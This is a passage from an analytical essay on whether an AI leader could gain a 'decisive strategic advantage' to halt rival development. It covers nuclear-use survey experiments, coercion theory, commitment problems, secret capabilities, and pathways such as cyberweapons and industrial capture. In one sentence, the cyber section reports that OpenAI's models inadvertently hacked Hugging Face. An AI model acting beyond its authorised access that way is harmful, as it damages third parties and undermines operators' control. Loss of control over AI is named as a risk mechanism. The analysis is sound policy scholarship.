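Most research on willingness has nevertheless been about nuclear weapons. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against using them has developed since 1945, so strong that leaders come to regard their use as unthinkable. Schwartz (2024), reviewing the debate, writes that the taboo might restrain a government through its leaders' consciences, opinion at home or opinion abroad. Tannenwald's evidence includes officials who spoke of an absolute prohibition, and polls that seemed to show little support for nuclear use. She also points out that the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, where its opponent could not have retaliated with them.

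The Vietnam case suggests that leaders may choose not to use an advantage even when they have no direct retaliation to fear. But American leaders may also have thought that nuclear weapons would achieve little against guerrillas in a jungle, or that using them might bring in China or the Soviet Union. The historian Matthew Jones adds that American officials worried about looking racist if they used the bomb in Asia again. That concern about reputation might not protect a European or Russian target.

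A true taboo should hold even when the benefits of breaking it increase. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains that this makes the idea testable. An experimenter can change the military benefits of a nuclear strike and see whether people change their minds.

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) had a sample of Americans read a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and the United States could attack the site with either nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally effective, compared with about two-fifths when the conventional strike had a 70% chance and about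 half when it had a 45% chance. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly to fear setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies.

This experiment is the most relevant to a DSA because the attack is meant to stop a weapons project. But al-Qaeda had already attacked the United States and could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so approving a strike on its laboratory is very different from approving one on China's.

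### Killing civilians to save soldiers

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) posed a much harder moral choice. Three representative groups of Americans read mock news articles about a war with Iran, modelled on the end of the war with Japan, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. In the articles, the United States could either continue a ground offensive that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. One group read about a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, another about one that would kill two million, and the third about conventional bombing that would kill 100,000.

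War on the Rocks reports that more people preferred the bombing to the ground offensive in both versions with 100,000 deaths, but more preferred the ground offensive with two million deaths. When Sagan and Valentino asked instead whether people would approve if the president had already chosen to bomb, at least 59% said yes in every version. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

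The figure of about 60% for two million deaths measures approval of a strike after it has happened, so it does not show that most Americans would choose one. It does suggest that a president who ordered such a strike could expect majority support at first, so public opinion may be a weaker restraint than polls about preferences imply.

### Do the results hold elsewhere?

Dill, Sagan and Valentino found in 2022 that much the same pattern holds in Britain, France and Israel. Schwartz ran three experiments in the United States and one in India that kept the earlier scenarios but changed which country carried out the strike. Support for nuclear use was high throughout, and participants approved of a strike by an ally about as readily as one by their own government. They were less supportive when the attacker was not an ally or partner, but this was also true of conventional attacks.

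In 1950 NSC-68, an influential American policy paper, predicted that a nuclear war would lose the United States more support abroad than at home. Schwartz's findings suggest that it may have overestimated the reaction among allies. However, his participants judged an ally's strike from a safe distance, while the west Europeans of 1950 expected the Red Army to invade.

Other experiments found more resistance to using nuclear weapons. Lauren Sukin found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using them first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were much more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO. Support also fell when researchers gave people vivid descriptions of civilian suffering or reminded them of ethical norms.

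Schwartz calls the studies with nuclear-armed opponents a relatively easy test of the norm, because the participants had reason to fear retaliation. A DSA that let the leader disarm its rival would remove that fear, and the leader's public might then behave more like the Americans who read about Iran. If so, part of the reluctance seen today would disappear as soon as the leader gained the advantage.

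These experiments are good evidence against an absolute taboo among voters, but weak evidence about what a president would do, and weaker still about whether one would start a war to halt a rival's research. The participants were members of the public, whereas the order would come from a handful of officials who would have to live with the result. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) also object that the fictitious scenarios leave out real political stakes and context. Their own experiment, in the months before the 2016 election, used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in *International Organization*, calls the experimental evidence impressive but contested, and argues that weaknesses in the underlying theory limit what we can infer from it about the future.

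### Objections to including will

Political will can change very quickly. If the definition includes will, a country could gain or lose a DSA through an election, a coup or a brief crisis, without building or dismantling anything. Eisenhower expressed different attitudes within one year. Pimpale could reply that ability changes too, and that "plausible" allows for the range of leaders who might hold office. This reply works if the analyst specifies a period, but even a small yearly chance of willingness adds up over time. If a government has a 1% chance of being willing each year, and the years are independent, it has an 18% chance of being willing at least once in 20 years. It is unclear whether that counts as plausible political will.

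Nobody can observe will directly, and leaders may not know what they would do until they face the choice. But ability is also hard to verify, and analysts do have some evidence of will, such as a government's past wars, official policy and treatment of officers who call for an attack. The removal of General Anderson, for example, was evidence about whether the Truman administration was willing to attack, but not about whether the next administration would be.

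Military planners often say they must prepare for what a rival can do, because intentions can change faster than anyone can build a defence. They don't always follow this rule. Britain and France could destroy many American cities, but the United States does not plan its defences around that. The rule makes more sense between hostile states, particularly if the advantage would last for decades. A Chinese planner would be taking an enormous risk by deciding that America had no DSA because its current president was peaceful.

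New technology can also make a government willing to use an advantage. A government that would never kill ten million people to stop a rival might agree to kill a thousand, or to disable computers and kill nobody. The less lethal weapon is a different pathway and deserves its own assessment, but an analyst who had reported only "no DSA" for the more lethal one would have given no warning that the government was one improvement away from having one. The effect of an improvement also depends on why the government held back. A more precise nuclear weapon might remove an objection to killing civilians, but it would do much less to overcome an objection to nuclear weapons as such or to starting a war.

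The strongest reason to keep willingness in the definition is that a definition based only on ability still partly depends on it, because how much retaliation a government would accept depends on its will. An analyst can mostly avoid this problem by judging ability only by whether research and industry would survive retaliation, and treating the government's tolerance for losses as part of whether it would act.

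### Reporting the two separately

An analyst could report two estimates instead of one verdict. Let a be the chance that a halt would succeed if the leaders ordered it, and w the chance that they would order it within a stated period. The chance of a successful halt in that period is then a × w.

Suppose a cautious democracy has a = 0.9 and w = 0.02, while a reckless dictatorship has a = 0.2 and w = 0.5. The chance of a successful halt is about 2% for the democracy and 10% for the dictatorship. Under the working definition neither has a DSA, because the democracy lacks the will and the dictatorship lacks the ability. But if a crisis raised the democracy's w to 0.5, its chance would rise to 45%. Without better weapons, the dictatorship's chance could not exceed 20%, even if it were completely willing.

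The numbers a and w are not independent, because leaders are more willing to act when they expect to succeed. An analyst should therefore estimate w assuming that the leaders know a, and state the circumstances and number of deaths on which the estimate is based.

The table applies each approach to the same cases. The ratings of will are rough judgements, and the last case is hypothetical.

| Case | Bostrom: could dominate the world | Working definition: could halt rivals, and plausibly would | Separate report |
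|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1946 | No | No | Ability very low, will low |
| United States, 1950 | Probably not | No | Ability doubtful, will low |
| United States, 1954 | Arguable | No | Ability higher but exposed to retaliation, will low |
| Weapon that kills 99% of people, held by terrorists | Yes, if the survivors could rule and rebuild | Yes, if the survivors could continue research | Ability uncertain, will high |
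| The same weapon, held by a democracy | Same as for the terrorists | No | Ability uncertain, will close to zero |
| Weapon that disarms all rivals with few deaths, held by a democracy | Probably | Probably | Ability high, will uncertain and likely to rise in a crisis |

Sytsma's DEA would exclude all six, because none of these advantages comes from an economic lead that reinforces itself.

Reporting capability and willingness separately seems better than either definition alone. "Decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) would then mean the ability to halt all rivals while continuing one's own development, and every claim that somebody has one would come with an estimate of how likely they are to use it. This keeps Pimpale's point that the bioweapon's significance depends on who has it. It also lets people say that a government has a DSA and is unlikely to use it, which is the situation a well-meaning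 leader in a technology race would presumably hope to be in.

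## Whether a threat alone can make rivals stop

A leader that would rather not use its advantage might still get what it wants by revealing the advantage to its rivals. If the capability is public, Pimpale thinks "the mere threat of use" can make them back down. A DSA could then settle a technology race without fighting, because the rivals would close their laboratories. But states often threaten force to make another state change course, and these threats usually fail.

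### Threats that deter and threats that compel

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory of coercion in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, whose first chapter, "The Diplomacy of Violence", distinguishes it from brute force. A state uses brute force when it takes what it wants by overcoming its opponent's strength, and coercion when it relies on its power to hurt. That power works best "when held in reserve", because the opponent gives in to avoid pain it hasn't yet suffered. Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation. The leader in a technology race can bomb a laboratory without its rival's help, but it needs that help to get inspectors into every data centre and learn about secret projects.

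In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he coined the word "compellence" for using a threat to make an opponent do something, as distinct from deterring it from starting something. A state can deter by drawing a line and waiting, but to compel, it usually has to start something unpleasant and keep it up until the opponent acts. It also has to set a deadline that gives the opponent enough time to comply, but not so much that it can ignore the demand. And it has to say how much is enough, because "Go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "Stop where you are" is clear.

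Schelling treats a demand to stop something already under way as much like compellence, because the opponent must change its behaviour. A demand that a rival close its laboratories is of this kind, while a demand that it not train a system above a certain size is closer to deterrence, provided nobody has trained one yet. A relative halt should therefore be easier to obtain by threat than a complete one, but only if the ceiling is fixed and everyone can see it. If the ceiling is the leader's own level, the rival can't tell how high it is, because that level keeps changing and the leader probably keeps its best work secret.

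Every threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a reason to stop only if he expects to be spared when he does. With a deterrent threat, the assurance becomes more credible over time, because every day that he stays put and nobody shoots is further evidence for it. Somebody told to move back a mile is harder to reassure, because he must also believe that nobody will then demand a second mile. Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government. North Korea said publicly that it had learned from Libya's case that disarming leaves a country open to attack.

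### How often compellent threats succeed

*Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) examines 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened to use force. Some episodes involved more than one challenger, so there are 242 challenger-target pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. It counts a threat as a success only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger used no force.

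| Comparison | Success with the nuclear advantage | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger has nuclear weapons | 20% | 32% |
| Challenger has them and the target does not | 16% | 33% |
| Challenger has nuclear weapons, adjusted for other factors | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without them, adjusted | 24% | 40% |

Once the figures are adjusted for conventional strength, the stakes and similar differences, the gap between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could easily be chance. The data therefore give no sign that nuclear weapons help a threat succeed, though they do not establish that the weapons weaken it. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, that using them would bring a huge international backlash, and that a challenger's survival is rarely at stake. The United States could not frighten North Korea into returning the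 crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran into freeing American embassy staff in 1979. Neither country had nuclear weapons, and each would have lost very little materially by giving in.

Using an older dataset of international crises, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig found instead that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal wins more often. He argues that this state expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. Kroenig (2013) also criticized the dataset behind an earlier article, Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). He complained that hardly anything in the dataset predicts success, and that weaker states tend to do better where a result is statistically significant. He took this as a sign of faulty coding.

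But Sechser and Fuhrmann raise a good objection to Kroenig's data. Roughly 85% of the crises in the older dataset involve no coercive threat, and studies of this type often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq had rejected the American ultimatum. Kroenig may be right about who wins crises, but a victory that required fighting doesn't show that a threat would have been enough.

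Their own data have weaknesses too. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* points out that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons. This could distort any comparison with other states. The choice of which state to call the challenger can also be arbitrary.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have overlooked how states get into these confrontations. A state that expects to give in usually does so early, so the two states still in a confrontation are fairly evenly matched in strength and commitment. The nuclear balance therefore can't predict which will yield, but it should matter more when a nuclear threat takes the target by surprise.

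*Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), a draft article, lists only ten compellent nuclear threats since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threats to Japan after Hiroshima and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. With so few cases, reclassifying the outcome of one changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

The 1969 case is the closest to what a leader in a technology race would attempt. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but this had no result. In August, the Soviet Union asked other governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on the real facilities, and China then returned to border talks. The Soviet Union had threatened the nuclear programme but asked only for negotiations, and China kept building bombs.

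None of these challengers had a DSA, so the figures may understate what a DSA could do. A leader able to disable a rival's laboratories with few deaths would face a smaller backlash than one threatening to destroy a city, and its threat would be easier to believe. However, one of the main things a DSA is supposed to provide is freedom from nuclear retaliation. States that threatened non-nuclear opponents already had that freedom, and they succeeded only 16% of the time.

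### The price of giving in

Suppose that a rival would lose H if the leader carried out its threat. Complying costs C, and the rival expects the leader's later demands to cost it a further E. If q is the chance that the leader would punish defiance, the rival does best to comply when

qH > C + E

Suppose the punishment would do the rival 100 units of harm (H) and giving in would do it 30 (C). If the rival expects no further demands, it yields when it thinks the threat is more than 30% likely to be carried out. If it expects later demands to do another 40 units of harm, the threshold rises to 70%. If it expects them to do 70 or more, the threat won't work, because giving in would be at least as bad as the punishment.

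The rival may also fear that the leader will attack even if it complies. Let r be the chance of this. This adds rH to the expected loss from complying, and the condition becomes qH > C + E + rH.

| Cost of expected later demands (E) | Chance of attack despite compliance (r) | The rival complies if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 70% |
| 40 | 20% | 90% |
| 40 | 30% | No threat works |

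A leader can raise q by acting aggressively, for example by destroying an empty test site or moving forces into position. But this also makes the leader seem likely to demand more later, so E and r may rise as well.

### Why "stop developing technology" is so hard to demand

The 1962 demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba was about as easy to meet as such demands get. It covered specific missiles on one island, American aircraft could photograph them leaving, and the removal took weeks. In return, President Kennedy could offer a simple assurance that the United States would not invade.

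A rival can never finish complying with a demand to halt research. When compliance takes a long time, Schelling writes, the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. It can't sensibly promise to end a six-week bombing campaign after six months of good behaviour. British commanders who bombed the villages of raiding tribes in the Middle East therefore demanded actual hostages, partly so that they could enforce the terms later without bombing again. There is no obvious equivalent for AI research. The leader would have to keep its threat effective for decades, including against any countermeasures the rival was developing in secret.

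The leader would also have to catch violations. The chance of punishment, q, is the chance that the leader detects cheating multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If it detects 60% of violations and acts on 80% of those, q is 48%. That is enough to deter the rival that expects no more demands, but not the one that expects demands worth 40. The second rival would cheat even if the leader acted on every violation it detected, because q would still be only 60%.

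Of the failed threats that Sechser and Fuhrmann list, the closest to a demand that a rival stop came in 1998, when the United States and Britain told Iraq to readmit weapons inspectors. Iraq refused, even though it had lost a war seven years earlier and had no nuclear weapons. The two countries then bombed it for four days, but no inspectors returned until 2002.

Monitoring a rival indefinitely is expensive for the leader too. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) notes that a state may prefer to fight if the long-run cost of deterring an opponent exceeds the expected cost of eliminating the threat. If policing a halt costs the leader 5 a year and a war would cost it 60, a leader planning more than 12 years ahead would expect war to cost less. A rival that recognises this has reason to fear an attack even if it complies.

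### Giving up future bargaining power

War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight anyway. One of his answers is that they can't always commit to keeping a settlement. This problem is worst when they are bargaining over something that affects their future strength. In one of Fearon's examples, a state that concedes territory may make its opponent strong enough to demand more.

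Technology fits this description even better than territory does. A rival that stops its research loses the benefits of that research and falls further behind every year, which leaves it less able to resist the next demand. In the earlier example, incurring C makes E large.

Powell showed that several apparently different causes of war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The side about to become weaker would accept a fair share of the future if it could be sure of getting it. But Powell argues that the side about to become stronger will want to break any promise of that share, and that its opponent, foreseeing this, acts while it still can.

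A version of his model shows how large the problem can be. Two states divide something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war now would permanently destroy a fifth of that value and leave the winner with the rest. The rival has a 40% chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 a year to it, or 320 over the ten years. If it halts its research instead, its chance of winning a later war falls to 10% after the first year. The leader then has to give it only 0.1 × 80 = 8 a year to keep it from fighting. Even if the leader gave it all 100 in the first year, the rival would get a total of 100 + 9 × 8 = 172, which is less than 320, so it prefers to fight.

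Both would do better if the leader kept a promise to give the rival 35 every year. The rival would get 350 in total and the leader 650, compared with the 480 that the leader can expect from war. But after the first year, nothing would stop the leader from cutting the payment to 8.

The argument holds only if the rival still has a reasonable chance of winning, or at least of doing serious damage. If its chance of winning had already fallen to 10%, fighting would be worth only 80 to it over the ten years, and the leader could easily offer that much. A threat is therefore most likely to work after the leader has pulled well ahead. It is more dangerous while the leader is still pulling away, because the rival can see what it would lose by complying and can still act to prevent that loss.

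### Public and secret capabilities

A threat works only if the rival knows roughly what it is facing, which makes it hard to threaten a rival with a secret capability. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long consider a state that claims to have such a weapon without offering proof. Its opponent would probably assume that it was bluffing.

Most scholars had concluded that states would nearly always keep these capabilities secret. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes gain from revealing them. They are more likely to do so if the capability could be duplicated and the opponent may be unable to develop countermeasures. The examples below come from their earlier article.

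| American capability | Could the Soviet Union counter it? | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of missile submarines, 1960s | Yes, with quieter submarines | Concealed it, until spies gave it away |
| CANOPY WING, a reported programme to disrupt Soviet military command, early 1980s | Yes, fairly easily | Concealed it |
| Interception of air-defence radio traffic, 1983 | Only slowly and at great expense | Revealed it, to show that Moscow was lying about the airliner it had shot down |
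| Stealth aircraft, 1980s | Not quickly, if misled about how they worked | Let the effect be known and spread false details |

The submarine case shows how much damage exposure can do. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold secret messages to the Soviet Union from 1968 until his arrest in 1985. According to DOSITS's *The Cold War*, this helped Soviet intelligence learn how well the American network of underwater listening stations worked. Green and Long say the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it lost. American intentions were much less secret. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led any reasonable analyst to infer that the United States planned to hunt Soviet missile submarines. So a state can let an opponent know what it intends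 to do while hiding how well it can do it.

The stealth campaign is the most promising model for a leader that wants to threaten rivals. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, likewise recommends disclosing what a weapon can do and withholding the technical details. In 1988 the CIA had seen no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter stealth. But a stealth bomber still works when an enemy knows it exists, whereas a rival that learns only that its command software has a flaw may search for the flaw and find it.

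Green and Long's two conditions suggest that a leader would usually hide, if possible, a capability that could give it a DSA. Such a capability is likely to be unique, and a rival that feared for its independence would devote all its resources to a countermeasure. The leader might be unable to hide something as visible as a shield of orbiting interceptors, and would then have to hope that its rivals could not respond in time.

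### Can a secret capability give a DSA?

The working definition does not mention threats, so a leader could meet it with a weapon that nobody else knows about, if using it would be enough. That condition is hard to meet if the weapon works only once. Suppose a cyberattack wrecks every rival data centre, and the rivals repair the damage and fix the vulnerability within six months. The leader has gained six months and has nothing left to threaten them with. A single use could be enough if the attack instead disabled the rivals' nuclear forces for a day and the leader used that day to destroy those forces.

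A secret capability can also become a public threat after its first use. Japan did not know that the United States had an atomic bomb until one destroyed Hiroshima, and President Truman then threatened to drop more. Downes and Glaser classify this as a success for a surprise threat, but caution that Japan may have had other reasons to surrender. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan two days after Hiroshima. Truman's threat was credible because Japan could not stop the next bomber, even after learning about the bomb.

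A government that delays using a secret weapon risks losing it, because a rival may discover and fix the weakness it exploits. If the chance of that is 20% each year, the weapon has only about a 51% chance of still working after three years. A government that fears this loss is under pressure to use the weapon early. Pimpale expects covert capabilities to cause more harm than public ones because covert ones have to be used. According to Holmes, a secret weapon also tends to perform worse than its designers expect, because its operators never get to practise under realistic conditions.

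A leader might also combine force with deterrence and skip compellence. It could destroy the rival's laboratories without warning and then use its nuclear weapons to deter retaliation. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review published by the Arms Control Association, describes a similar tactic, in which a nuclear state changes the situation on the ground, as Russia did in Ukraine, and its victims are afraid to resist. The leader would not need the rival's cooperation at first, but once the rival began to rebuild, the leader would need either that cooperation or another attack.

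### Making the leader's promises believable

Even a strong threat can fail if the rival fears later demands, so a leader has an interest in limiting what it could do later. States have sometimes done this. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) gives the examples of creating demilitarised zones and abandoning arms programmes. An AI leader might agree not to build orbital interceptors, for instance, though the rival would want to check that it was keeping the agreement.

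Verification is the usual proposal, and it helps the leader know whether the rival is complying. It helps the rival less, because learning from inspectors that the leader was breaking its word would be of little use to a rival that could no longer respond.

Pimpale's idea of putting missile designs or an AI model in escrow, for release if the leader cheats, is meant to preserve such a means. The material would lose value as the leader advanced, so the leader would have to keep replacing it with newer work. Its holder would have to be someone the leader could neither bribe nor overpower. Rivals would also need time to build missiles from the designs. If that took two years, a leader that had decided to break its promise would have two years to attack. An AI model would be useful sooner, at least to a rival with enough chips to run it.

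*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, proposes continuous sharing instead. In its model, the laggard gives up the most dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Paying the laggard money fails because a leader paying in instalments will stop once the laggard is too far behind to rejoin the race, while a laggard paid in advance can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain. The arrangement can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly, but when the rewards for winning are high, the gap between the two sides must be neither too small nor too large.

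Stafford and Trager's real-world model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances partly explain this, as Stafford and Trager acknowledge. Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, because the same AI model can often be used for both.

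This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a DSA gently. The leader's promise is believable because the laggard could still resume the race. A leader with a DSA could prevent that, so the laggard would have to rely on the leader's goodwill. The same problem applies to the most convincing assurance a leader could give a nuclear rival, which would be to leave it a few submarines that the leader couldn't find.

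In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clear that it will win, then offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept a regime of non-proliferation and safety norms. He thinks earlier arms control would be unstable because a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead within months. He also thinks rivals who know they have lost will have no option but to negotiate.

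Aschenbrenner may well be right about a rival that has already lost. If the rival thinks punishment is certain, q is 100%, and in the earlier example it gives in even though it expects later demands worth 40. But it would have given in without the promise, so the promise matters mainly earlier, while the rival is deciding whether to let the United States get so far ahead. He expects a strong incentive at that stage to disable the enemy's computing clusters. To remove that incentive, the United States would have to make its promise years earlier and persuade China that a future president, with nothing left to fear from China, would still keep it.

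## Judging which pathways qualify

A claim that some country has a DSA, or soon will, is incomplete until somebody explains how the country would stop its rivals. Pimpale asks the same six questions about every pathway:

- How plausible is it that an actor could use it to achieve world domination?
- How ready is the technology? Drones already exist, for example, while nanotechnology would need fundamental breakthroughs.
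- Which actors could use it? Some pathways may be open only to countries, and others to anyone with access to the AI.
- What materials does it need? A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological one needs a laboratory, but a cyberweapon needs only a computer.
- What is the breakout time? Here Pimpale asks how long the actor would have to control the AI, and whether a few hours would be enough for a rogue employee, or a few days for a military coup.
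- What could others do to counter it?

The question about plausibility uses Bostrom's standard, and none of the six questions covers whether the actor could continue its own development, so an analyst also has to apply the tests in the working definition.

### Eight candidates

Pimpale lists eight candidates, each of which might be enough on its own: a disarming strike, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, industrial capture, social engineering, cyberweapons, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". Social engineering means manipulating people, whether a few officials or a whole electorate. Pimpale doesn't define industrial capture, but the term presumably means controlling so much of the world's production that rivals cannot manage without the leader.

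The table roughly rates each candidate pathway against five tests. "Yes" and "no" mean that experience largely settles the question. "Disputed" means that the evidence or arguments conflict, and "untested" means that there is no real case to learn from.

| Candidate | Halts rivals | Own progress continues | Survives retaliation | Beats rivals' reaction | Owner would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
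| Disarming strike | Untested; the leader must still close the laboratories | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Drone swarms | Untested on this scale | Probably yes | Disputed; submarines are hard to reach | Disputed | Yes, in war |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Disputed | Disputed; a disease could spread back | No; the rival's missiles remain | Disputed | Some groups yes, most governments no |
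| Industrial capture | Disputed | Yes | No; the rival's missiles remain | Disputed; slow and visible, but rarely a cause of war | Yes |
| Social engineering | Disputed | Yes | Disputed; victims may not know whom to blame | Disputed | Yes |
| Cyberweapons | Only briefly so far | Disputed; both sides use similar software | No, so far | Disputed | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
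| Unknown means | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied |

No pathway passes every test. The methods governments use most freely, such as hacking and trade restrictions, do the least against nuclear weapons. A disarming strike targets those weapons directly, but a government would find it the hardest method to order.

### Cyberweapons

AI has made it easier to find weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company critical of the project, counts 37,966 findings in the ledger, only 217 of them marked as fixed.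 The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

These figures make the defenders look worse than they are. The ledger includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic has withdrawn. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Even so, an attacker with a similar model could probably find flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers could fix them.

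Finding a flaw is the first step in an attack. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of this year's officially catalogued flaws and knows of only two that attackers have used. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, quotes a VulnCheck researcher who thinks AI is so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. This is reassuring about criminals but less so about states. A state might collect flaws for years and use them all on one day, and counting attacks would not reveal the stockpile beforehand.

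AI agents can also break into systems themselves. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The signatories of an industry letter in August expected AI to carry out more attacks and more complicated ones in the following months. They also said that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

The most striking evidence is about cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses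 are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods.

A state that alone knew how to break widely used encryption might be able to read its rivals' messages, steal their research and find their hidden laboratories. But the December discoveries don't seem likely to let anyone halt their rivals for long.

If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a rival laboratory some months behind may find them too. A replacement is also ready. The newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that this newer encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants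 organisations to move their highest-priority systems to it by the end of 2030, so some targets could stay exposed for years. But their number will keep falling, and a rival that has read the same announcements can move its own systems faster.

The leader is exposed to the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to change their systems over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. A government that kept such a discovery secret in order to use it would leave its own laboratories vulnerable to anyone else who made the same discovery.

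The effects of even a much more destructive cyberattack might not last. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of past cyberattacks as often temporary and reversible. When Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its 2022 invasion, Ukraine recovered quickly. Cyberattacks have helped most when the attacker was already far stronger and soldiers decided the outcome. Caracas, for example, briefly lost power while American forces were entering Venezuela.

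Bahrami and colleagues think AI will change this by letting an attacker strike again faster than the victim can repair the damage. They cite two attacks on Iran's petrol stations, which they attribute to Israel. The first disabled about 80% of more than 4,300 stations in October 2021. The second disabled about 70% in December 2023, even though Iran had two years to improve its defences. But the stations had reopened before the second attack. The lead authors work for security companies, which gives them a commercial interest in the threat. They acknowledge that open sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign.

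They propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. In a simple version of this idea, the attacker disables a share a of the working systems each week, and the defender repairs a share r of the broken ones. The share that works then settles at

r/(a + r)

If the attacker disables systems as fast as the defender repairs them, half the systems work. To keep 90% of them out of action, the attacker must disable systems nine times as fast as the defender repairs them, and to keep 99% out of action, 99 times as fast. The attacker must sustain this for as long as the halt lasts, while the defender disconnects its most important machines and replaces its software. AI also speeds up repair. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, automated systems found 86% and patched 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted.

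A cyber campaign that kept a nuclear power's laboratories shut for years might also provoke nuclear retaliation, which no cyberattack is known to prevent. On present evidence, cyberweapons do not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, though they could be an important part of one.

### Industrial capture

Industrial capture would be slow, public and hard to reverse. If AI made American factories so productive that foreign manufacturers could not compete and closed, the United States could refuse to sell a rival what it needed to catch up. This pathway combines a decisive economic advantage with an act that halts the rival.

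CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) offers a framework of five mechanisms through which the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence develops: growth and productive capacity, influence through information, military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and political effects. All five are relevant to industrial capture, but not all of them help the leader.

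Economic growth matters most. A RAND model compares one economy in two futures, one with AI agents that can replicate themselves and one with narrower AI tools that help people work. Between 2025 and 2045, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster with agents. If a leader had agents for all 20 years and its rival had only tools, the leader's economy would roughly double relative to the rival's. That would be an enormous shift in power, but probably not enough for the leader to stop its rivals. In 1945 the United States made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and that did not prevent the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb.

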